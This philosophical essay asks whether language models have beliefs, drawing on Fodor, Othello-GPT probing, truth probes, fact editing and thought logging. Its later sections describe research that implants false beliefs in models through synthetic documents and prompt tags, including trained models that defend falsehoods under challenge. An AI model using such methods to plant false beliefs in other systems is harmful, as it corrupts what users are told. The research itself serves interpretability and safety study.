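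1. If a system has some mental capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which the capacity is enough.
2. Language models fail at some of these tasks.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of their successes, and we should be less confident that they have it.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure may have some other cause. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. That is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's ark. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". They answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, even in versions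 where the mother had just died.

This is a good reason not to draw large conclusions from single mistakes. But such excuses need a limit, as do Schwitzgebel's for people who act against their beliefs. If we count successes as evidence of belief but excuse every failure as a slip, no test could count against belief. The strawberry mistake can be excused because its explanation rests on a known fact about how models receive text and predicts which other questions they will struggle with. Nothing comparable explains why an appeal to friendship should make a model abandon its claim about the Earth's shape, unless the model was only playing along.

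People also argue that we shouldn't attribute beliefs to models because they merely predict the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this description doesn't rule out beliefs, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't rule out that she thinks it will rain. A model may have to reason to predict the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", but calling this "next-token prediction" doesn't settle whether it does.

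They finally propose a minimal notion they call "F-belief", after Fodor. A system has an F-belief that P if it has an internal state that means that P and has the causal role that common sense gives to belief. They call this undemanding because it requires no consciousness, emotion or self-awareness. They claim that it picks out a real kind of mental state that people and machines could share, but not that it captures everything about human belief. Shevlin, one of the four, adds in his own paper that belief may come in degrees along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with others. A chess computer's states would score low because they concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about.

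F-belief requires little of a mind, but it is still a deep notion in Schwitzgebel's sense. A model could pass every test of belief* and still not F-believe that Paris is the capital of France, if no state inside it had that meaning. The behaviour makes such a state more likely, since it would be surprising if a model could plan a tour that avoids the French capital without representing which city that is. Confirming that the state exists requires evidence from the model's activations and weights.

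## Whether a model's internal states are about anything

A state inside a language model could cause it to leave Paris out of a tour without meaning Paris, just as a spring moves a clock's hands without meaning anything. Fodor's formula requires a mental sentence that means that P, so a defender of the language-of-thought account has to explain how states get their meaning, or "content", and whether training on text can supply it.

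Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' activations meet conditions from each of the leading theories of content. Activations could have content even if the sentences a model writes do not, just as someone who reads French aloud phonetically has thoughts of her own whether or not the French sentences mean anything when she says them.

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire. In 1981 Dretske gave this idea a strict definition, on which a state carries the information that P only if, given certain background conditions, the probability of P when the state occurs is 1. Others require only that the state make P more probable. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a general measure called mutual information:

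*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X*) is our uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. If *X* is whether there is a fire and *Y* is whether there is smoke, the difference between the two uncertainties is greater than zero.

Researchers can use probes to test whether a model's internal states carry information about something. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, for example, trained probes that could predict the locations of places and the dates of events from Llama 2's activations. If content were just information, this would be enough to show that some of the model's internal states have content.

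A state can carry information about something without representing it. Yetman points out that his map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink. He therefore adds three conditions. The system must be able to use the information, using it must enable the system to behave reliably with respect to the thing represented, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. Yetman uses the map to find his way around, but nothing he does with it concerns the ink.

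Dretske's strict definition has a different problem, since a state that occurs only when P is true can never be mistaken. He answered that a state gets its content during a learning period, when it does carry the information that P, and can be mistaken later. A language model has an obvious learning period, but its training text includes errors, lies and novels, so even during training few of its states could have occurred only when a particular claim was true.

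### Horses, and cows in the dark

Fodor wanted a causal theory that left room for mistakes. Suppose the mental symbol HORSE occurs in someone's head when she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. If a symbol means whatever causes it, HORSE means *horse or cow in the dark*, and she was right both times. Fodor's solution, called asymmetric dependence, compares the two causal connections:

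1. Horses cause HORSE, and so do cows in the dark.
2. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows in the dark would stop too, because they cause it only when she takes them for horses.
3. If cows in the dark stopped causing HORSE, perhaps because her eyesight improved, horses would still cause it.
4. So the connection with cows depends on the connection with horses, and not the other way round.
5. HORSE therefore means *horse*, and the cow caused a mistake.

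This theory is awkward for a language model trained only on text, because horses affect the model's "horse" state only through what people write about them. If people started using another word for horses, "horse" would still activate the state in the already trained model, but horses would no longer have the same connection to it. The connection with horses seems to depend on the connection with the word, so by Fodor's test the state may mean the word rather than the animal.

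People face a version of this problem, because a horse has to affect someone's senses before it can affect her thoughts. Fodor can reply that no particular sight or sound is essential. She might recognize a horse by its shape, smell or hoofprints, and if one of these failed, she could still use the others. Something similar may be true of models. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku found the same core features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese. The model's state is therefore not tied to a single word. But if the model has only text, horses can affect that state only through what people write, and a critic can say that the state represents talk about horses rather than horses.

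Goldstein and Levinstein give two other replies to causal worries. One is that cats cause people to write about them, and this text causes the model's states, so a causal chain connects cats to the model. The other is that representation doesn't always need a direct cause. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. These examples show that an indirect connection can be enough for representation, but not whether a model's state represents cats or another link in the chain, such as the text about them.

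### Resemblance and function

On structural theories, a state represents something because relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. A map represents a town partly because the distances between its marks match the distances between places. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 for this kind of structure by showing it grids of 0s containing a single 1, with labels for some directions. GPT-3 could then label other directions, even in rotated grids. After seeing numerical codes for shades of red, it could also predict codes for blues. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that relations among text-only models' internal representations of colour words partly matched human judgments of which colours are similar.

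Structural resemblance alone doesn't determine what a state is about, because the same map could fit two towns with identical street grids. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this and suggest adding other conditions.

On teleosemantic theories, what a state is about depends on the function it was selected for. A toad has a state that makes it snap at small, dark, moving objects. Because this state helped the toad's ancestors catch flies, its function is to respond to such objects, and it misfires if something else sets it off. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training can also give a model's states functions, because it keeps weight changes that reduce prediction errors. They don't think it matters that training adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error, whereas natural selection works on random mutations.

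Which function the training selects for matters more. Even for the toad, philosophers disagree about whether the state represents small dark objects, flies or food. A critic can say that training a language model selects only for predicting text, so the model's states have no function concerning horses. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a means of predicting text. This is a good reply, since the function of hearts is to pump blood even though they evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. But to apply it to a particular state, researchers need evidence that the state improves prediction by tracking horses rather than some regularity in the text. Later training complicates matters further by rewarding answers that people like, which may not be the answers that track the facts.

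### The Othello experiment

Looking for a representation of the world is easier when the world is very small. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter many squares.

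Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello. They gave it only the moves so far, as a sequence of square names such as F5 and D6. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 140,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, the second's 5.17 per cent, and an untrained network's 93.29 per cent.

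To check whether the network had just memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for probes trained on an untrained network. But the activations might hold only a record of the moves, from which the probe computes the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) notes that probes mainly show whether and how a network encodes information, not how the network uses it.

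Li and colleagues therefore tried a causal intervention:

1. They gave the network the beginning of a game and used a probe to read the board from its activations.
2. They chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe read a black disc there instead of a white one.
3. They let the network finish its computation.
4. They compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out.

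Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions after the change averaged 0.12 errors on the altered boards, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered boards, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change. The network had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it can't have memorized what to do.

This is strong evidence that the network uses a state that represents the board. The altered state also behaves like a mistake, because the network predicts moves that would be right if E6 were black, although the moves it has received imply that E6 is white. In one example, changing a disc in a single layer wasn't enough because the next layer restored the original colour, so Li and colleagues had to repeat the change in later layers.

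Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, had done badly at reading whether a disc was black or white. They were up to 99.6 per cent accurate when Nanda and colleagues trained them to read "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding the right list of numbers to the activations then changed a disc from "yours" to "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors. "Black" and "mine" can pick out the same disc, so this is a small case of the distinction behind opacity, between which object a system represents and how it represents it.

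### How general these internal models are

The network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board. It may have used a shortcut, since few squares are still empty by then. Other researchers have argued that it computes moves with thousands of narrow rules about board positions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes a general standard. A network uses a "world model" if it computes its output through an internal state that represents a simplified version of the world, and if that state isn't a trivial result of the network's data or task.

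Other networks have predicted well with much less coherent models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for trips in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips, and a probe could identify the current intersection 91 per cent of the time. But the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a measure of whether it allowed the same options for the rest of a trip after two different routes to the same intersection. The share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent when each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being a random detour, and to 8 per cent when the chance was 10 per cent. A network trained on random routes coped far better with detours, but the map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its directions still included physically impossible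 streets.

The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the tests, but the version trained on championship games treated many identical boards differently. The training data may therefore matter as much as the architecture. Random games include all sorts of positions, most of which experts avoid.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks could use what they had learned for a new task. They trained one to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The formulas that best fitted the network's answers were nonsense. They differed from one sample of solar systems to the next, and one ignored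 distance altogether.

They also took a network that already predicted Othello moves and trained it to output the board. It often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The network's state might therefore represent the board, or only as much of the board as determines the legal moves. In the interventions on single squares, the predictions followed changes to individual discs, which supports the first reading, at least for the network that Li and colleagues studied. A network could also represent the board but fail to use that representation when it learns a new task.

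A related problem concerns the representations a language model builds from text it has just read. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that these representations may not be available for later predictions. If so, a model could have states that are about something but make little difference to what it later says.

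### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning for a system itself, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, a very intelligent octopus listens in on an underwater cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to imitate their messages without seeing the islands. When one person invents a catapult and wants to discuss it, Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail to do so, because it can't connect the words to anything.

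Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things they can't see. They also point out that many current models process images as well as text, so an objection based on the lack of sensory input doesn't apply to them. A defender of the objection can answer that an image reaches the model as more numbers. But light reaches the brain as nerve signals, so the same reasoning would imply that human brain states aren't about anything outside the brain either. Whether internal states are about outside things depends on whether the signals have the right connection to those things, and the theories of content disagree about what that connection is.

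Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, regard Othello as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller. They trained seven language models on the game and found that the models' internal representations were so similar that one model's could be matched to another's with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Predicting two moves in a row was harder than predicting one.

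Agreement between models doesn't connect any of them to a physical board. A program generated the 20 million random games, so nobody placed a disc in any of them. Othello is also an unusually easy case for grounding, because the moves and the rules completely determine the position, whereas sentences about horses don't determine the facts about horses. The Othello experiment shows that a network can build an organized internal state from sequences of symbols, but it doesn't show how text could connect such a state to actual horses.

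### Word statistics and readings without representation

Another objection is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which combine words according to statistical patterns without any reference to meaning. The first phase of training does reward only prediction, but it doesn't follow that the trained network contains only statistics about words. As Goldstein and Levinstein say, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics book. Othello-GPT was trained only on sequences of moves, and it developed an internal state that tracks the board. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes poetry, it activates possible rhyming words before writing the line that leads to them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only considers the next word.

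Inferentialists, such as Sellars and Robert Brandom, explain content by inference. On their view, "horse" means what it does partly because "this is a horse" implies "this is an animal" and rules out "this is a number". A language model's training text contains a vast number of such inferences, which is a reason to think inferentialism is the theory most favourable to it. Brandom, however, treats inference as a social practice in which speakers take responsibility for their claims, give reasons for them and withdraw them when they conflict. GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat in one conversation and rejected it at the start of the next, so it is hard to say which claim it had taken responsibility for.

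Inferentialism would also not establish the separate inner symbol for each concept that Fodor's account requires, because a system could follow the right inferences without one. Fodor objected to inferentialism too. He argued that if all of someone's inferences about horses determine what she means by "horse", two people who disagree about horses can hardly ever share a belief about them. Inferentialists usually reply that only some inferences determine meaning, but then they have to say which ones.

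Anti-representationalists can accept every experiment on Othello-GPT and still ask why we should say that its activations represent a board, rather than just that they cause its output. William Ramsey complains that researchers use "representation" for almost any cause between a network's input and its output. Yetman answers that representations explain how behaviour stays reliable when conditions change. We can explain how a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points by saying that it represents where the feeder is, whereas a purely physical explanation would be different each time. The Othello case supports him, because the hypothesis that the network represents E6 as black predicts which moves it will favour in many positions, including impossible ones. We could make the same predictions from a list of activations only if we already knew how they related to the board.

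### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer could do all this without understanding anything comes from the philosopher John Searle. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook and boxes of Chinese characters. He doesn't know any Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to find the right characters to pass back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle's argument is roughly this:

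1. In the room, he follows a program for answering questions in Chinese.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So following a program isn't enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that Searle is only a part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorized the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others suggest putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. Searle answers that he could sit inside the robot and handle symbols from the cameras without knowing what they stood for.

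Although Fodor defended computationalism, his reply, published alongside Searle's article, agreed that running the right program isn't enough for having thoughts about the world. He disagreed about the robot. Searle had described one way of connecting symbols to the world, through a man shuffling them in the robot's head, and Fodor argued that this showed at most that Searle had picked the wrong way. Other connections could still work, as those between people's brains, their senses and the objects around them evidently do.

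This reply fits Fodor's general view that computation explains how thoughts lead to other thoughts, and that a separate theory explains what the thoughts are about. In 1991 he went further and argued that the room doesn't run the program in the relevant sense, because a man intervenes between each symbol and its effects. Searle called this reply desperate. The earlier reply is more plausible, and it applies directly to language models. We can't tell whether a model's states have content from the fact that it only computes. That depends on how the states connect to the world, and asymmetric dependence raised a problem about that connection for models trained only on text.

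### What understanding could be

People disagree about whether models understand, partly because they use "understanding" to mean different things. It can mean having internal states with content, using those states well, or consciously grasping what something means.

Othello-GPT may understand the board in the sense of having internal states about it. Using those states well requires more than having them, and is a matter of degree. In another experiment, a network learned to add numbers on a scale that wraps around like a clock. It first memorized the examples and did badly on new ones, but with more training it developed a general method that worked on both. The network trained on orbits never learned a comparably general method for the force of gravity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar distinction from Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, who separate having concepts and tracking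 the state of the world from discovering general principles that connect the facts.

Conscious grasp is the experience of a sentence in a foreign language suddenly making sense. It doesn't guarantee that someone can use an idea, as students discover when they seem to follow a proof in a lecture and then can't do the exercises. Searle's example is most convincing about this kind of understanding, because we can imagine sitting in the room without knowing what the characters mean.

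On the language-of-thought account, a language model could have the first two kinds of understanding, because Fodor's formula doesn't mention consciousness. A psychofunctionalist could still deny that a model has them if it reasons well but very differently from us.

Schwitzgebel's belief* requires a model to use information well, so a model could believe* that horses are mammals even if nothing inside it passed Fodor's test for being about horses. In his account, full belief also requires consciousness. Interpretivists such as Dennett hold that the best interpretation of a model's behaviour would determine what its beliefs were about.

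Some philosophers hold that all content ultimately depends on consciousness. If they are right, a model that could never be conscious would have no states with content, so it couldn't have beliefs even on Fodor's account.

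## Whether anything inside a model plays the role of belief

To continue a detective story, a model has to keep track of what the butler says, what the inspector suspects and what happened in the library. Its activations may represent that the butler was in Paris on the night of the murder. But this could be the butler's alibi, the inspector's theory or a fact of the story, and the model need not take any of these to be true of the real world. A model also has to represent its user's opinions, even when they are mistaken. Representing that P is therefore not enough for believing it. Fodor's formula also requires relation B, the causal role that separates believing that P from supposing it or attributing it to someone else.

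One sign that a state inside a model plays the role of belief is that the model relies on it across many different tasks. Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that merely represents this opinion can use it to predict what the user will say next, but will still answer "Canberra" when asked where the Australian parliament sits. A model that shared the opinion would probably get that question wrong.

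In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for something like an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They look inside the model because we learn less from its behaviour than from a person's. We can offer someone a dollar if P or a dollar if Q and see which bet she takes, but a model can't collect the money. This contrast has weakened since 2024, because agents now act as well as talk. Researchers can also read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

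Such a tag would partly fill the role of the belief box, but the language-of-thought account also requires the tagged representation to have parts, and a model could tag a pattern that had none.

### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. Each comes in degrees, and each suggests a test:

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly mark truths as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Researchers can test this with settled claims, such as "Paris is in France".
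- **Coherence.** The marks should fit together logically and survive rewording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark, and a sentence and its negation should get opposite ones.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work on different subjects. Researchers can develop it on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about plants.
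- **Use.** The model should rely on the state as a believer relies on a belief. Researchers can change the state and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If they switch the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, the model might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper.

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a condition, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help explain why models perform so well. They also follow Davidson, who thought that an interpreter must start by assuming that people are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Once researchers can identify a model's true beliefs, they can look for its false ones. Accuracy is less suitable for a model deliberately trained on falsehoods, and Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that reasonableness might be a better standard for such a model.

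The uniformity condition partly reflects what is useful to researchers. A model might track the truth about numbers in one way and about cities in another, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense. Fodor could say the same, because different mechanisms could implement relation B in different areas. A lack of uniformity would make beliefs harder to find without showing that there were none.

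Use is the main condition that separates belief from other attitudes. A state that tracks what an encyclopedia would say could be accurate, coherent and uniform, but it is a belief only if the model also relies on it in tasks that aren't about what encyclopedias say. Use is also the hardest condition to test. If researchers switch a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, they know that "is" should become more likely as the next word. They can't make such a simple prediction about a belief, because its effects depend on what the believer wants. For example, an honest person and a liar can both rely on the same true belief but say different things.

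### Contrast-consistent search

Most attempts to find a truth tag use probes. An ordinary probe learns from sentences that researchers have labelled true or false, so it can learn only from sentences whose truth they already know. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on coherence alone:

1. Write pairs of sentences, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, in which the second negates the first, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".
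2. Run each sentence through the model and record the activations for its last word at a chosen layer.
3. Rescale the activations so that the sentences with "not" and those without it have the same average and spread. This is meant to hide which is which.
4. Train a probe *p* that turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1, and adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, across the pairs:

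[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence. If the probe gives 0.9 to one sentence and 0.1 to the other, the first term is (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 and the second is 0.1² = 0.01, so the loss is 0.01. If it gives both sentences 0.5, the loss is 0.25. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.8, as though both were probably true, the loss is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

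Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Any feature that flips when a sentence is negated can score just as well:

| What the probe tracks | "The earth is flat" | "The earth is not flat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the sentence is true | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Whether a flat-Earther would agree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Whether the sentence lacks "not" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The test in the second row faces the problem of the butler and the inspector again, because a character's consistent opinions satisfy it as well as the truth does. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to texts such as film reviews, probes trained without labels tended to detect Alice's opinion instead of the one in the review.

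Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found the problem in the third row. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracy above 80 per cent on many datasets, but only 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same basic design as ChatGPT. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, using Meta's LLaMA 30b. At one layer the probe's loss was only 0.003, but it was right 56.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Its average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, because the rescaling had failed to hide the word "not" and the probe had learned to detect it.

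Even a probe that tracked truth in this way wouldn't measure how confident the model was. Training pushes the probe toward extreme answers however confident the model is, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

### Truth probes and negation

Training probes on labelled statements helps, but less than one might expect. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on thousands of statements labelled true or false, on topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on topics left out of the training. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, the probes classified statements of scientific fact correctly 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing.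 When they trained new probes on the original versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

The first probes had evidently learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann compare them to an image classifier that learns to recognize cows by the grass they stand on. Adding more negated sentences to the training data would remove this shortcut, but others would remain. Researchers can confidently label only well-settled claims, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and pass the same tests.

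An accurate probe could also mislead by extracting information from activations that the model uses quite differently or doesn't use at all. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing the tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them.

Later probes work much better on negated statements. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that large enough models arrange true and false statements along a direction in their activations, and that this direction carries over from one dataset to another. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found one direction along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, and a second that reverses for negated statements.

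This could explain why the early probes did worse than chance. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that mixes the two directions gives a score of roughly

*t* × (*g* + *q* × *s*)

where *g* is the weight it puts on the general direction and *q* the weight it puts on the one that reverses. If *g* is 1 and *q* is 2, a true affirmative statement scores 3 but a true negated statement scores −1. Trained only on affirmative sentences, the probe has no reason to prefer one direction to the other, and it will get negated sentences backwards whenever *q* is larger than *g*.

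Better probes improve the evidence for accuracy, coherence and uniformity. Marks and Tegmark also tested use. They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered its activations along the supposed truth direction, and found that its answer changed. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, but because the task was to say "true" or "false", it might represent only which answer the question calls for. A model that believes umbrellas keep people dry should also use that fact when nobody has asked whether it is true. Friedman and Duede say that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use unclear, and there is still no consensus about whether these models have beliefs.

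### Editing a stored fact

A truth probe tests whether a model represents a sentence as true while processing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) places standing beliefs in the model's weights. To find these beliefs, researchers have tried tracing stored facts and then changing the weights.

Kevin Meng and colleagues carried out the best-known study of this kind, on GPT-J and other models. As Chalmers describes it, the tracing worked as follows:

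1. They gave the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answered "Paris", and recorded its activations.
2. They ran it again but scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They put back the recorded activations a few at a time to see which ones restored the answer.

Activations just before the output mattered most, as expected, but some in the middle layers also mattered a good deal. The researchers then changed the weights in a middle layer so that the model answered "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit affected more than the sentence it targeted.

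The edit didn't change every related answer. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". Unedited models have similar gaps, as with Tom Cruise and his mother, so this failure alone doesn't show that the edit missed a belief. The method also treats "cheese" and "fromage" as quite separate, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that an edit can attach to a word instead of a concept.

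Locating a fact in a model also did little to help researchers edit it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues compared the layers where they had traced facts with the layers where edits worked best, and found almost no relation between them. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where they had found little sign of it by tracing.

This makes sense because tracing identifies activations that can restore an old answer, whereas an edit only has to produce a new one. Each layer of the network adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so a strong enough addition at any of several points can outweigh what is already there. A successful edit may therefore leave the original fact in the weights and override its effect on the answer.

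If the weights held a single sentence meaning that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and every process that needed the fact used that sentence, then replacing it should change all the relevant answers at once. Editing the weights has not done this. But an edit that leaves the old fact in place can't show that there was no such sentence, so the experiments are only weak evidence against the language-of-thought account.

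### Implanted beliefs

More training can spread a change further than a single edit does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe falsehoods, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each falsehood, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true and had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this training with putting the falsehood in a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights.

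They measured how deeply a model believed the falsehood in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked for the code for a smart oven, for instance, and for a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They asked it to find mistakes in a text that repeated the claim, and they had another model argue against it for four turns.
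- **Internal similarity** is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for things it learned in the ordinary way.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. Prompting and training on documents both did well on generality, except with the most absurd claims. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

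Prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged, while the trained models mostly kept it and some tried to convince their opponent. Letting a trained model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. The training worked less well on blatant falsehoods. For example, the model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

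A standard truth probe mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, in both prompted and trained models. But prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure. The probe may therefore have been detecting something like "true according to what I've been told", which a test for belief has to distinguish from "true".

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on all but one of the 60 subjects to see whether the probes could classify the one left out. The probes could tell most implanted falsehoods from truths, but they failed on the most plausible falsehoods, including every false claim about events after the model's original training data ended. A probe's success doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves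 the claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have exploited a trace of that difference.

On Schwitzgebel's account, there is good reason to say that a model believes* the claim about cakes if it applies the claim across many tasks and defends it in argument. The experiment is less informative for a defender of the language-of-thought account, because it doesn't show whether one internal state or many separate ones produce the model's answers. It shows only that training changed the weights so that they support the right pattern of answers.

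A claim in the prompt can also come closer to belief than those prompted models suggest. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag stating the fact. They then put new false claims in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model counted as believing a claim only if it acted on it without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions it did so 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. It was less robust than models trained on a single fact, and abandoned the false claim more often when a user insisted that reliable sources contradicted it.

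Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of private disbelief. They used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations in the middle of the network into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the tag, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. They still appeared for other falsehoods in models that had learned just one falsehood from documents, so this kind of training doesn't remove the signal in general.

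The missing words are still weak evidence of belief, because someone writing a story about dragons doesn't have to keep thinking that dragons aren't real. When the researchers then rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, its score rose again, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned not to state where the fact came from.

### Thought logging

All these methods start from a sentence that researchers have chosen in advance. Chalmers would like to find out what a system believes and wants without knowing in advance where to look. He calls this programme "propositional interpretability" because it explains a system by its attitudes to propositions. Its central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a second system that takes in the computational facts about a model, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and lists the model's attitudes over time.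 For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Each entry has to give the attitude as well as the proposition, as Fodor's formula does. If we had only a list of active concepts that included killing and humans, we wouldn't know whether the model was representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions would be better, but we would still need to know whether the model believed that a war had broken out or was trying to start one.

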